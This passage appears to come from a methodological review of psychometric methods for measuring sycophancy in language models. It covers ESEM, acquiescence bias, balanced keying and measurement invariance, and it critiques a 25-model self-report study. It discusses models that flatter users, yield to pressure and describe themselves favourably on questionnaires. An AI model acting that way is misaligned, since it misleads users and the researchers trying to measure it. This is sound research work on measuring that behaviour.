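ESEM is limited in group comparisons because the analyst must set either all the loadings for a set of factors rotated together equal across groups, or none of them. In the earlier case where only item 1's loading changed between generations, the analyst could not free that loading while keeping the others equal.

A two-stage approach avoids this problem. The tutorial *ESEM within CFA* explains that the analyst runs the exploratory part first and uses its results as starting values in a confirmatory model. To keep the rotated axes in place, the analyst fixes each factor's variance at 1 and fixes the cross-loadings of one chosen item per factor at their rotated estimates. These are again m² restrictions, so the fit does not change. The chosen items serve as markers, with cross-loadings fixed at small values instead of zero. All the other loadings are now ordinary parameters,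 which the analyst can free or equate one at a time.

The drawback is that the fixed cross-loadings no longer have standard errors. The second model treats the direction of each axis as known, although the first stage only estimated it.

The tutorial presents the approach partly as a workaround because lavaan, a widely used R package, did not yet fully support ESEM. Lavaan now has exploratory blocks, and the package described in *(Bifactor) ESEM with Continuous (MLR) or Ordered (WLSMV) Data* (2026) uses them. The two-stage version is still useful for freeing single loadings.

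### Does it excuse badly written items?

Replication Index's *Review of fit indices are insensitive to multiple minor violations* (2025) objects to treating the correlations between items as a fact of nature that a model should describe, because researchers wrote the items. It argues that if the items do not show the intended pattern, researchers should write better ones and test them on new data. It adds that exploratory analysis cannot reveal every fault that makes an item less valid.

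In a large sample, the strict confirmatory model's misfit revealed the fault in item 3. An ESEM of the same data fits perfectly, and the fault appears only as a loading of .30 in the table. A far worse item, with a loading of .10 on sycophancy and .60 on warmth, would fit just as well.

The objection is stronger for language models than for people, because researchers can test new items on models quickly. Contreras collected all the self-reports for the study, more than 250,000 answers, in eight days. Still, an analyst can't know which items to rewrite without estimating their cross-loadings, and ESEM does that better than a strict model with modification indices.

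Konold (2023) describes a strategy in which the analyst fits both the exploratory and confirmatory models, compares their loadings and factor correlations, and also compares their fit if a χ² difference test rejects the confirmatory model. For a new sycophancy scale, a large gap between the two models' factor correlations would be a good reason to revisit the item wording. If the correlations agree, the confirmatory model is more attractive because its solution does not depend on a rotation.

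### Twenty-five models describe themselves

The study by Contreras is one of the few to apply ESEM to language models' answers. The 25 models came from 17 developers and included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Each of the 240 statements appeared in a fresh conversation on every run, at temperature 1.0, and the model had to rate it with a whole number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). About half of the statements for each of the 12 planned dimensions were reverse-keyed. Another 60 items, which offered a choice of responses to a scenario, were excluded from the factor analysis because their format differed.

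Contreras explored the first 15 runs of each model and used the other 15 for confirmation. Weighting every row by 1/15 changes the nominal sample size but not the correlations between items, so the factors stay the same.

Contreras had planned to choose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which keeps only factors larger than those in random data. This gave 19 factors. Many had three or fewer high-loading items, and Contreras attributed these small factors to differences in method. Repeated runs of the same models may also have raised the number. Twenty-five models can differ along at most 24 dimensions, and each model's answers were very stable from run to run. If the random data contained 375 independent rows, most of those dimensions would look larger than chance.

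Contreras then compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose five, because that solution kept the most items, replicated best between the halves and was easy to interpret. Contreras used oblimin, an automatic rotation method that lets factors correlate, without a target specifying where sycophancy should load. Of the 100 items that met the loading rule, 29 loaded on responsiveness, 26 on deference, 19 on verbosity, 16 on guardedness and 10 on boldness. The five factors explained 31.2% of the variance in the full set of 240 items.

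One of the 12 planned dimensions contrasted sycophantic agreement with honest disagreement. Nine of its 20 statements survived, spread across four factors: three on responsiveness, three on deference, two on verbosity and one on guardedness. The statement about expressing agreement instead of voicing an objection loaded −.48 on responsiveness, so endorsing it lowered a model's responsiveness score.

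### How well the five factors fit

Contreras preregistered four fit criteria for the strict confirmatory model. The CFI and the Tucker–Lewis index (TLI), which resembles the CFI but compares misfit per degree of freedom, had to be above .90, and the RMSEA had to be below .08. The fourth criterion concerned the standardised root mean square residual, an average of the differences between observed and predicted correlations, but Contreras did not compute it. The model met only the RMSEA criterion, and Contreras then switched to ESEM. The table also shows a smaller version with the four best items per factor. The RMSEA values for unrelated items can be calculated from the published indices.

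| Items | Model | CFI | TLI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | All items unrelated | 0 | 0 | .114 |
| 100 | Strict confirmatory | .528 | .518 | .079 |
| 100 | ESEM | .646 | .605 | .072 |
| 20 | All items unrelated | 0 | 0 | .19 |
| 20 | Strict confirmatory | .864 | .839 | .076 |
| 20 | ESEM | .943 | .865 | .069 |

The ESEM used target rotation, according to the paper's list of departures from the preregistered plan, but the paper does not give the target. The natural target would have been a table based on the first half's factors. The omission does not affect either of the main results, because the fit indices are the same for every target and the φ values come from separate exploratory analyses of the two halves.

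Contreras attributes the strict model's poor fit to the restrictiveness of such models for broad, personality-like traits, but this explains only part of it. In the 100-item data, freeing the cross-loadings that the strict model fixes at zero removed a quarter of its excess misfit (the amount by which χ² exceeds its degrees of freedom), so the other three quarters must have another cause. In the teaching data of Marsh and colleagues, freeing the cross-loadings removed about 65%.

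The published indices also contain a small error that makes the fit of Contreras's 20-item ESEM look worse than it is. The model's CFI and TLI together imply 80 degrees of freedom, but a five-factor model of 20 items should have 100. Setting the directions of five correlated factors takes exactly 20 restrictions, so the program probably counted these as free loadings. With the right number, the CFI would be about .95 if the sample size was 375. The 100-item results would hardly change.

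### Why RMSEA looks acceptable when CFI is poor

An RMSEA of .072 meets the preregistered criterion for RMSEA, but a CFI of .646 is far below the one for CFI. In *Understanding the Comparative Fit Index*, van Laar and Braeken (2021) point out that the misfit of the CFI's baseline model depends on the data, so the same amount of misfit in a model can produce quite different CFIs. In one example, two models differ by 2 units of misfit. Their CFIs are .96 and .88 when the baseline misfit is 25, and .96 and .56 when it is 5.

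The baseline's own RMSEA shows what happened here. From the definitions of the indices,

RMSEA of baseline = RMSEA / √(1 − TLI)

which gives about .114 for the 100 items. A model with no factors at all would therefore miss the RMSEA criterion of .08 by only .034. Many of the 4,950 pairs of items are weakly related, so even that model has little misfit per degree of freedom. To reach a TLI of .90 in these data, a model would need an RMSEA of about .036. The preregistered criteria looked like a matched set, but the one for RMSEA was much easier to meet.

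The two ESEMs have almost the same RMSEA but CFIs of .943 and .646, mainly because the 20 selected items have stronger correlations, with a baseline RMSEA of .19. The CFI of .943 applies to these 20 items, which represent the factors best, and is not evidence of good fit for the other 80 in the published questionnaire.

Lai and Green warn against treating such a disagreement as evidence of a particular fault, because the two indices evaluate misfit from different perspectives and their cutoffs are arbitrary. Models of long questionnaires also tend to fit badly. Herbert Marsh once claimed on an email list with 1,500 members that conventional confirmatory analyses of questionnaires with five to ten factors and at least 50 items almost never reach a CFI above .90 and an RMSEA below .05. Marsh and colleagues report that nobody offered a published counterexample. Even so, a CFI of .646 is very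 low for a model with free cross-loadings.

Some of the misfit may come from the small number of models. With 25 models, chance correlations between unrelated items are about .2 in size, and running each model 15 times does not reduce them, because each model largely repeats its own answers. The usual χ² cannot be calculated for 100 items from 25 rows, so the published indices probably treat the 375 rows as independent. With that many independent rows, chance correlations would be about .05, so larger ones count as misfit. So five factors could describe language models in general quite well and still fit these 25 badly.

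### Congruence instead of fit

Given these results, Contreras bases the claim of replication on φ. Contreras had preregistered the comparison of halves, so it was planned before the confirmatory model failed. In another check, Contreras averaged each model's first 15 runs before factoring, and every factor matched the original with a φ of .990 or more. Random variation between runs therefore did not produce the factors.

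But φ can't replace the fit indices, because it compares only the five columns that the analyst extracted. If the models differed along a dozen stable dimensions, extracting the five largest from each half would still give nearly the same columns twice. The second half was also not fully independent, since Contreras used both its fit and its agreement with the first half to choose five factors over six or more. Confirming that choice would require other language models. Contreras also left out one developer at a time, which is a partial test.

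The evidence supports the narrower claim that these 25 models describe themselves consistently along five recognisable dimensions, but it does not establish that five are enough. The factor names still depend on a reading of the items, because the paper reports neither the ESEM's target nor standard errors for its loadings. An analyst could rotate the same solution towards a target with a sycophancy column, built from the nine surviving statements, and the CFI would still be .646.

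## Could an anchored factor be a response bias instead of a trait?

Naming a factor after its items assumes that models respond to the content of those items. A language model may instead agree with most statements, or reject most of them, whatever they describe, which psychometricians call a response bias. Because models differ in the direction and strength of this bias, it can make answers to different items correlate across models, just as a trait would, and factor analysis can return it as a factor. If an analyst anchors that factor on a few statements about sycophancy, it will be labeled sycophancy even though it measures a tendency to agree with statements in general.

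### Telling agreement from content

Reverse-keyed items distinguish a trait from a response bias. A sycophantic model should agree with the invented marker "When a user insists that my correct answer is wrong, I tend to change it" and reject a reversed version that ends "I keep my answer". A model that agrees with statements regardless of their content will accept both.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write one answer as

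x = m + k(θ − m) + b + e

where m is the midpoint of the response scale, θ is the model's position on the trait, b is its response bias and e is noise. The keying k is +1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. This is a confirmatory factor model with every loading fixed. The trait has loadings of +1 and −1, the bias has a loading of 1 on every item, and nothing remains to rotate.

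Averaged over many items, the noise disappears. A model's mean answer is then θ + b on forward-keyed items and 2m − θ + b on reverse-keyed ones. Across models, the covariance of the two means is

Cov(θ + b, 2m − θ + b) = σ²(b) − σ²(θ)

because the terms that involve both θ and b cancel. A negative covariance means that models differ more in the trait than in the bias, and a positive one means the opposite. This holds even if trait and bias are correlated.

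The size of the bias takes one more assumption. If trait and bias are independent, both means have variance σ²(θ) + σ²(b), so their correlation ρ is the covariance divided by that sum. Rearranging gives the bias's share of the combined variance:

σ²(b) / (σ²(θ) + σ²(b)) = (1 + ρ)/2

### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, to 56 instruction-tuned models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. In people, the correlation between mean answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items ranged from −.69 for agreeableness to −.82 for neuroticism. In language models, it was positive for all five traits, from +.61 for agreeableness to +.81 for extraversion. By the formula, bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of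 the variation between people.

Five of the models gave the same number to every item. Without them, the correlations were still +.55 to +.74, which puts the bias share at about 78–87%. Trouble with negation doesn't explain the result either, since leaving out reverse-keyed items that contain a negation hardly changed it.

Some models were biased towards agreement and others towards disagreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) similarly reports that some current models strongly favour "yes" on yes/no questions, while others strongly favour "no". The average bias of a pool of models can therefore be close to zero even when bias causes most of the differences between them.

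Ten of the 56 models were proprietary, including three Claude and three GPT-5.4 models. On the instruments with both kinds of item, the average size of their bias was .23, compared with .48 for open-weight models and .09 for the average person. The proprietary models' forward–reverse correlations were still positive, but ten models are too few for a firm estimate, and developers have released stronger models since these tests in April and May 2026. Among the open-weight models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, model size made little difference to the bias.

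High reliability does not rule out a response bias. Meyer and colleagues measured how well the items within each of 24 risk-taking instruments, both questionnaires and behavioural tasks, agreed after recoding. In language models, this agreement correlated −.95 with the proportion of reverse-keyed items, compared with −.41 in people. For the models, instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items had a Cronbach's α of .85 to .96. On balanced instruments the items hardly agreed, and one task had an α of −.52. Under the response model, α for a balanced scale of n items turns negative when the bias variance is more than n − 1 times the trait variance.

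If a model tends to agree with items regardless of their content, an analyst can change its trait profile by choosing which items to include. Suppose a model's actual trait level is at the midpoint of a five-point sycophancy scale, but its answers are biased one point towards agreement. It scores 4 on forward-keyed items and, after recoding, 2 on reverse-keyed ones. Meyer and colleagues found gaps between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed scores in all 56 models, and the gaps were larger on the risk instruments than on the personality questionnaire.

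These results may overstate the problem for questionnaires written for language models. An item such as "I like to go to parties" gives a language model little to respond to, which leaves more room for bias. People show a similar effect when an item has no clear meaning. In *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, respondents rated statements about whether they could change their "gavagai", a word with no meaning. Their answers formed two clean factors, one for each direction of keying, with loadings of about .85 to .90. The same statements about intelligence formed a single factor.

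### What an unbalanced anchor measures

Suppose bias makes up 85% of the combined variance of sycophancy and bias, as it would if forward and reverse means correlated .70, and an analyst anchors "sycophancy" on forward-keyed markers only. Each answer is then θ + b + e, the sum of sycophancy, bias and error. The markers share only θ + b, so the factor is that sum. Its variance is σ²(θ) + σ²(b), and bias makes up 85% of it. The factor therefore correlates .92 with bias and only .39 with sycophancy.

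Fixing loadings at zero doesn't remove the bias, because the bias enters every item. Suppose sycophancy and warmth are unrelated traits, each with a variance of .15, and the bias has a variance of .85. If the six sycophancy and warmth items are all pure and forward-keyed, a strict confirmatory model with two correlated factors fits perfectly and gives a correlation of .85 between the traits. If the warmth items are all reverse-keyed instead, the fit is again perfect but the correlation is −.85, so whether sycophantic models look warm or cold would depend on how the items are worded.

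Mixing forward-keyed and reverse-keyed markers reduces the effect of response bias. If a proportion p of the markers is reverse-keyed, the average recoded answer is θ + (1 − 2p)b. The table leaves out item noise.

| Reverse-keyed markers | Share of the score due to bias | Correlation with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | .39 |
| 10% | 78% | .46 |
| 20% | 67% | .57 |
| 30% | 48% | .72 |
| 40% | 18% | .90 |
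| 50% | 0% | 1 |

One reversed item in ten is almost useless, while four in ten remove most of the problem.

### The keying of Contreras's five factors

Contreras balanced the keying within each of the 12 planned dimensions, but the scales for the five factors that emerged are each keyed entirely in one direction. According to the published scoring list, agreeing with any of the 29 responsiveness items lowers a model's responsiveness score, and agreeing with any of the 26 deference items lowers its deference score. Agreeing with any item on the other three scales raises the score on that scale.

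Some of the items contradict each other. A model's responsiveness score falls if it agrees that it follows a user's instructions exactly as stated, and also if it agrees that it treats them as a starting point. The score also falls if the model agrees that it hides its objections, or that it gives the same feedback whether or not the user wants praise. Gemma 3 27B had the lowest score, 1.49, which means it rated the 29 statements 4.51 out of 5 on average. It can therefore have rated no more than four of them 2 or lower.

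In the recoded data that Contreras factored, all 18 reverse-keyed responsiveness items load positively and all 11 forward-keyed ones load negatively. *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills* describes the same pattern in Brazilian students and attributes it to acquiescence, the habit of agreeing. Without a correction for acquiescence, one of the intended factors, amity, did not appear in the students' answers.

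So "responsiveness" may be largely a readiness to disagree with statements. The evidence for a response bias is weaker for the other factors. A single strong bias would make all five scales correlate, but seven of the ten correlations between the models' scale scores are .28 or smaller. The three largest do have the signs that a shared habit of agreeing would produce (responsiveness with boldness −.63, deference with guardedness −.64, responsiveness with deference .43). The verbosity items also have related content, since nearly all of them describe caveats, preambles and unrequested additions.

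Contreras checked for bias and found small gaps between forward- and reverse-keyed items on the retained scales, at most .22 points. Two of the scales had few reverse-keyed items to compare (two out of ten for boldness and two out of 19 for verbosity). A more serious problem is that "forward" and "reverse" refer to the planned dimensions, while the gaps were probably calculated after aligning the items with their factors, because models agreed so strongly with the deference items that any other calculation would give a gap of several points. After that alignment, a habit of agreeing shifts both groups of items equally and drops out of the difference. An average over the models would also miss a bias that is positive in some and negative in others. The small gaps are therefore weak evidence that the scales are free of bias.

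The same study shows that trying to fix a scale can make it worse. Contreras also gave the models a standard Big Five questionnaire, and its extraversion scale had an α of only .167. The forward-keyed items averaged 3.89 and the reverse-keyed ones 3.26, a gap that Contreras attributed to acquiescence. When Contreras kept only the forward-keyed items, α rose to .932. Based on Meyer and colleagues' results, we would expect this rise if the items measured mostly bias. The shortened scale had two of the largest correlations with the new factors, .53 with boldness and −.47 with responsiveness. A habit of agreeing would make the first correlation positive and the second negative. Neither was significant after correction for the number of tests.

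A sycophancy target built from the nine surviving sycophancy statements would be much better balanced than any of the five scales, because four of the statements are forward-keyed for sycophancy and five are reverse-keyed. With equal weights and the variances assumed above, bias would make up less than 7% of the score. But nobody has shown that the nine statements measure one trait, and they ended up on four different factors.

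### Balanced markers and a separate bias factor

Keying has to be balanced among the items that remain after selection, and within the factor they are meant to measure. Even then, *Measuring single constructs by single items* calls it improbable that balancing would remove acquiescence completely. For that to happen, forward- and reverse-keyed items would have to invite agreement equally, and negated wording would have to make no difference. Meyer and colleagues suggest a simpler variant, which reverses the order of the response labels on half of the items and leaves the wording alone. Nobody has tested this variant, but reversing the labels on every item did not help.

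An analyst can also include the bias in the factor model. Maydeu-Olivares and Coffman proposed this in *Random intercept item factor analysis* (2006). An ordinary factor model gives each item one intercept for all respondents, and theirs lets the intercept differ between respondents. With x as deviations from the item averages, as before, the model becomes

x = Λf + 1a + e

where 1 is a column of ones and a is the respondent's bias. Its loadings are fixed at 1 on the original answers, whatever the keying, and its variance is estimated. The bias must be uncorrelated with all the trait factors. The usual zeros, markers or target then set the directions of the traits.

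Aichholzer (2014), in *Random intercept EFA of personality scales*, added this factor to exploratory models of two Big Five questionnaires answered by German adults. The factor uses only one degree of freedom. For the 44-item questionnaire, adding it raised the CFI from .903 to .939. It also raised the congruence between the loadings and an ideal table, in which each item loads only on its intended factor, from .73 to .90. For the 60-item questionnaire, congruence rose from .78 to .84. Bias explained 7.5% of the variance in the first questionnaire and 2.8% in the second.

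*Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)* stresses that the model needs reverse-keyed items. If every item of a single trait is forward-keyed, the trait and the bias both have a loading of 1 on every item, and more data cannot separate them. In the example with 85% bias, two items with the same keying have a covariance of 1, and two with opposite keying have a covariance of .70 before recoding. Half the sum of these covariances is the bias variance, .85, and half the difference is the trait variance, .15. When only some of the scales are balanced, Aichholzer suggests using the balanced items to define the bias factor and estimating its loadings on the rest.

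Assuming equal bias loadings is much riskier for language models than for people. Suppose two items actually load 1.2 on the bias factor instead of the assumed 1. With a bias variance of .85, bias contributes 1.2 × 1.2 × .85 = 1.224 to their covariance instead of .85. The excess of .374 is about two and a half times what the trait contributes. When bias is only a few per cent of the variance, as in Aichholzer's data, the same error has little effect.

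For sycophancy, the assumption that trait and bias are uncorrelated is also doubtful, because a model that gives in to users may agree with questionnaire items regardless of their content. Meyer and colleagues argue that sycophancy does not explain their results, because it should push all models towards agreement and many leaned towards disagreement. That argument concerns the general cause of the bias, and sycophancy and the bias could still be correlated across models. An analyst can check for a positive correlation, which would make covariances larger between pairs of forward-keyed items than between pairs of reverse-keyed items. Even with such a correlation, half the difference between a model's forward and reverse means would give its position on the trait relative to the midpoint.

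Neither remedy deals with a model that describes itself favourably. Such a model denies that it flatters users and agrees that it corrects them, which on a balanced scale looks the same as low sycophancy. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) addresses this with a method from human testing that makes the respondent choose between statements instead of rating each one. If the statements are equally flattering, a model's tendency to describe itself favourably can't decide the choice. Simple counts of the choices show only which traits are stronger within one model, so comparing AI models requires a statistical model of the choices.

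### Stable differences beyond a uniform shift

A large response bias leaves open whether language models also differ in stable ways that depend on content. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, looked for such differences without using a questionnaire. Ten open-weight models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as morality, arousal and concreteness, five times each. For each scale, they divided a rating into five parts:

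rating = overall average + word + model + (model × word) + noise

The word term captures what all the models agree on, and the model term captures a uniform shift, which the paper treats as bias. The interaction term captures how one model departs from the others on one word, and repeating the ratings separates this from noise. The interaction accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for its association with gender. In simulated data without any interaction, the estimate never exceeded 0.033%. A model's departures on one scale were also easier to predict from its own departures on the other 13 scales than from those of other models.

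This is good evidence that models differ in more than how high they rate things overall. But the equation doesn't cleanly separate style from substance. A model that uses the ends of the scale more than other models do would add to the interaction term, even though this is also a response style. And because no scale was reversed, a model that really does judge everything more harshly would have that counted as bias.

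The interaction term is also much broader than a trait, because it includes every way one model treats one item differently. Most of it would be part of the noise e in Meyer and colleagues' response model. A sycophancy factor would have to be a pattern within the term that raises agreement with forward-keyed statements and lowers agreement with reversed ones. Word ratings show stable variation that such a pattern could come from, but they include no sycophancy items that could reveal it.

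## Does an anchored factor keep its meaning across language models?

The ways to test this depend on what a study treats as a respondent. If each language model is one respondent, it supplies only one row of data, so the analyst can compare only groups of models, such as older and newer ones. If one model answers as many personas, the analyst can compare it with another model or with people, but the factor then describes the personas rather than the model.

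Most developers have too few models for the first design. Contreras tested 25 models, with four from OpenAI, three each from Anthropic and Google, two from DeepSeek, and one from each of 13 other developers. Even four models are far too few for five factors. The persona design avoids this problem because one model can play as many characters as the budget allows.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) compared personas with a grid of parameter settings as ways of getting varied answers from one model. Most models had nearly the same average Big Five profile under both. This doesn't show that the two designs would produce the same factors, because averages can match even when the correlations between items are quite different.

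### What has to stay equal

Measurement invariance means that items relate to a factor in the same way in every group. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give a formal definition from the psychometrician William Meredith. For answers x, factor position f and group g, it requires

F(x | f, g) = F(x | f)

where F is the distribution of the answers. Two models with the same level of sycophancy should have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. In practice, researchers test this in stages, each of which adds a restriction to the one before.

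| Level | What is equal across groups | What the analyst can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items load on which factors | The general pattern only |
| Metric | Also the size of the loadings | Factor variances, and relations with other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average factor levels |
| Residual (or strict) | Also the item-specific variances | Raw scale scores, with equal precision |

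Metric invariance would let a researcher say that sycophancy varies more among newer models than among older ones. Saying that newer models are less sycophantic on average requires scalar invariance, which fails if even one statement's average falls for reasons unrelated to sycophancy. This can happen while φ stays at 1.

A factor can pass all four levels of invariance and still have the wrong name. If newer models agree more with every statement, and the items are all forward-keyed with equal loadings, the shift looks exactly like a rise in the factor's average. Scalar invariance still holds, so a researcher measuring sycophancy would report an increase even though only the models' tendency to agree had changed.

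### One rotation for several groups

An analyst who rotates each group separately cannot tell whether a difference between two loading tables comes from the items or from the rotation. Like ESEM, the method of Dolan and colleagues avoids this by rotating one shared loading table. With two groups, the covariances are

Σ₁ = ΛΛ′ + Ψ₁ and Σ₂ = ΛΦ₂Λ′ + Ψ₂

The first group is the reference, so its unrotated factors are uncorrelated with variance 1. The second group has its own factor covariance matrix Φ₂, so its variance on each factor can differ from the first group's. Rotation replaces Λ with ΛT in both groups, and Φ₂ with T⁻¹Φ₂(T′)⁻¹.

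The analyst first tests the unrotated model, adding equal loadings, equal intercepts and, for the strict level, equal item-specific variances. Once the intercepts are held equal, the model can estimate differences between the groups' factor averages. After these tests, the analyst chooses a target, refits the model with the rotation included, and calculates confidence intervals. If the loadings differ in the unrotated model, Dolan and colleagues see little point in continuing a joint analysis.

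This order suits a contested label like sycophancy. Two researchers who define it differently would use different targets, but they would get the same answer about whether the groups share a set of loadings. They would disagree only about where to put the axis.

The choice of reference group can still affect the axis. In the six-item example with the full target of ones and zeros and uncorrelated factors, suppose sycophancy has a standard deviation of 2 among newer models and 1 among older ones. The factor labelled sycophancy then contains .07 units of warmth per unit of sycophancy if older models are the reference group, and .10 if newer models are. The difference disappears if the target leaves item 3's warmth loading open, because the rotation then finds the true axes with either reference group. More generally, Dolan and colleagues show that the reference group doesn't matter if Φ₂ is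 a multiple of the identity matrix, a condition the analyst can test.

### Alignment for many groups

With dozens of groups, exact equality is unrealistic, and searching for the offending items one at a time can go wrong in many ways. Asparouhov and Muthén, who introduced ESEM, later proposed a method called alignment for this situation. It starts from the configural model, in which every group has its own loadings and intercepts and a factor mean of 0 and variance of 1. It then chooses new factor means and variances for the groups so that the rescaled loadings λ and intercepts ν differ as little as possible, by minimising

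Σ √(N_g N_h) · [q(λᵢg − λᵢh) + q(νᵢg − νᵢh)], with q(d) = (d² + ε)^¼

The sum runs over all items i and all pairs of groups g and h, N is a group's size, and ε is a small constant such as .01. The function q rises steeply for small differences and flattens for large ones. Minimizing the sum therefore favors a few large differences and many tiny ones over many medium ones, much as a rotation criterion favors a table with many near-zero loadings. Alignment also leaves the fit unchanged, as rotation does.

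In the earlier case where only item 1's loading halved among newer models, effects coding made the loadings of items 2 and 3 appear to rise by 24%. With alignment, they appeared to rise by only about 2%, which made it clear that item 1 was the one that had changed.

Alignment assumes that most items are close to invariant. If a training change shifted most of the sycophancy items together, the results would show a real change in the factor and identify the unchanged items as non-invariant. The original version also requires each item to load on a single factor, which is hard for statements about sycophancy to meet.

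### One model as a population

Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025), in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, had GPT-4o mini answer as about 300 British personas and compared its answers with those of about 300 real people. The personas were defined by age, gender and, in three of the four studies, ethnicity. Two of the four scales already existed. The researchers built the other two by factoring simulated answers, then gave those scales to people. They counted a level of measurement invariance as supported if adding its restrictions lowered the CFI by no more than .010 and raised the RMSEA by no more than .015.

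| Scale | Items | CFI, configural | Change, metric | Change, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of climate change (existing) | 15 | .894 | −.041 | −.091 |
| Confidence with technology (existing) | 25 | .953 | −.016 | −.031 |
| Shame and guilt about using AI (new) | 9 | .980 | −.008 | −.011 |
| Anxiety about AI (new) | 13 | .962 | −.006 | −.007 |

The climate scale failed at the first level. Cipriani and colleagues judged that metric invariance held for the two new scales and partly for the technology scale, and that scalar invariance held only for the new scales. One of those two results just misses their own cutoff. Residual invariance failed everywhere, but equal item-specific variances were unlikely from the start because they had averaged each persona's answers over three prompts, which reduces noise only in the simulated data.

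They suggest that scales built on simulated answers may transfer to people better than scales built on people's answers transfer to simulations. The new scales are also the shortest, so they have fewer items that could differ.

Despite invariance at the group level, the personas resembled individual people only weakly. On the technology scale, each persona had the same age and gender as a real participant, and their scores on the same subscale correlated between .20 and .34. The personas' content-creation scores correlated .24 with people's content-creation scores but .34 with their problem-solving scores. GPT-4o mini apparently reproduced how age and gender relate to general confidence with technology, but little that was specific to each skill.

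The study compares a language model with people, but a researcher tracking sycophancy needs to compare language models with each other. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, compared four models (DeepSeek V4-Flash, Qwen 3.5 Plus, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b) that simulated the same Americans. They used a network instead of a factor model. In the network, items are points, partial correlations are links, and a trait is a cluster of linked items. An item's "network loading" is the total strength of its links to the other items in its cluster.

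For a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, Gemma reproduced the human clusters with all seven amounts of background information, gpt-oss with four, DeepSeek with three and Qwen with one. No model matched people at the metric level, and more than half the items had significantly different loadings. The language models' clusters resembled each other more when the prompts contained more about each person. This agreement may come from the prompts rather than a shared trait, since the richest prompts gave every model the same person's answers to many other psychological questions.

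Zhang and Ma preferred networks because they expect scalar invariance to fail whenever a model's answers vary less than people's, but whether it fails depends on why they vary less. If the only reason is that the characters differ less in the trait, the factor variance falls and the intercepts can stay the same. If a model instead pulls every answer halfway towards the midpoint of 3, an item that averages 2 among people rises to 2.5 and one that averages 4 falls to 3.5. With equal loadings, no change in the factor's average can move the two items in opposite directions, so scalar invariance fails. In Cipriani and colleagues' data, variances differed between people and personas on every scale, yet scalar invariance roughly held on two.

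*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues that invariance is a useless measure of how well a language model simulates personality, because human populations often fail invariance tests too. This is a reasonable objection to using invariance to grade simulations. But invariance still matters when comparing average sycophancy in two groups, because unequal intercepts distort the comparison whether the groups consist of people or models.

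### Leaving out one developer at a time

Contreras removed each of the 17 developers in turn and factored the remaining models' answers again. This is the closest thing to an invariance test for models that answer as themselves. Oblimin can place the axes differently when the sample changes slightly, even if the five-dimensional space does not, so Contreras used orthogonal Procrustes rotation to align each new solution with the full-sample one before computing φ.

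The lowest of the five φ values in each refit had a median of .981 across the 17 refits, and in 13 refits every factor reached at least .90. The table also gives the lowest canonical correlation, which measures how well the two spaces match regardless of the choice of axes.

| Developer removed | Models | Lowest φ | Lowest canonical correlation | Items that kept their factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
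| OpenAI | 4 | .611 (verbosity) | .462 | 90% |
| Moonshot AI | 1 | .867 (boldness) | .591 | 96% |
| Google | 3 | .839 (boldness) | .618 | 94% |
| DeepSeek | 2 | .913 (guardedness) | .683 | 98% |
| Anthropic | 3 | .806 (guardedness) | .701 | 94% |
| Microsoft | 1 | .915 (guardedness) | .755 | 98% |
| Each of the other eleven | 1 | .955 to .996 | .870 to .992 | 100% |

These φ values are far above what chance would produce with so many items. But each refit keeps 21 to 24 of the original 25 models, so it uses mostly the same data as the original fit. High values are therefore expected, and the low ones deserve more attention.

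The published scores suggest why verbosity depends on OpenAI. GPT-5.4 Nano's self-reported verbosity score is 3.72 standard deviations below average, far lower than any other model's. Based on the squared standardised scores of the 25 models, this one model accounts for about 58% of the variance in verbosity. Contreras removed OpenAI's models only as a group, so the result doesn't show whether the other three matter. Guardedness has a similar problem with Anthropic, whose three models account for about 46% of its variance. When about half of a factor's variance comes from one developer's models, the factor may reflect that developer's training more than a dimension on which models in general differ.

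### What φ can hide after rotation

Canonical correlations compare the two five-dimensional spaces instead of the named axes. The first is the cosine of the smallest angle between a direction in one space and a direction in the other. The second is the same cosine for directions at right angles to the first pair, and so on. They are the singular values of Q₁′Q₂, where the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are unit vectors at right angles that span the two sets of loadings. Rotating the factors doesn't change them. The lowest correlation corresponds to the largest angle, which is 62 degrees without OpenAI and 54 without Moonshot.

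φ can miss such a gap because it looks only along the named axes. Suppose the full solution's five loading columns are at right angles and equally long, and that the new space contains four of the five directions exactly. The remaining pair of directions has a correlation of ρ. After Procrustes rotation, factor j has

φⱼ = 1 − uⱼ²(1 − ρ)

where uⱼ² is the share of the poorly matched direction that lies along factor j. The five shares sum to 1. With ρ = .591, a direction that coincides with one factor gives that factor a φ of .591 and the others a φ of 1. If the same direction lies equally between all five factors, each has a φ of .918, and the table looks reassuring.

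Removing OpenAI's models comes close to the concentrated case, with most of the loss on verbosity. Removing Moonshot's only model, Kimi K2.5, spreads the loss across boldness, guardedness and responsiveness, and every φ stays at .867 or above. Kimi's boldness score is close to average, so this is not another case of one extreme score.

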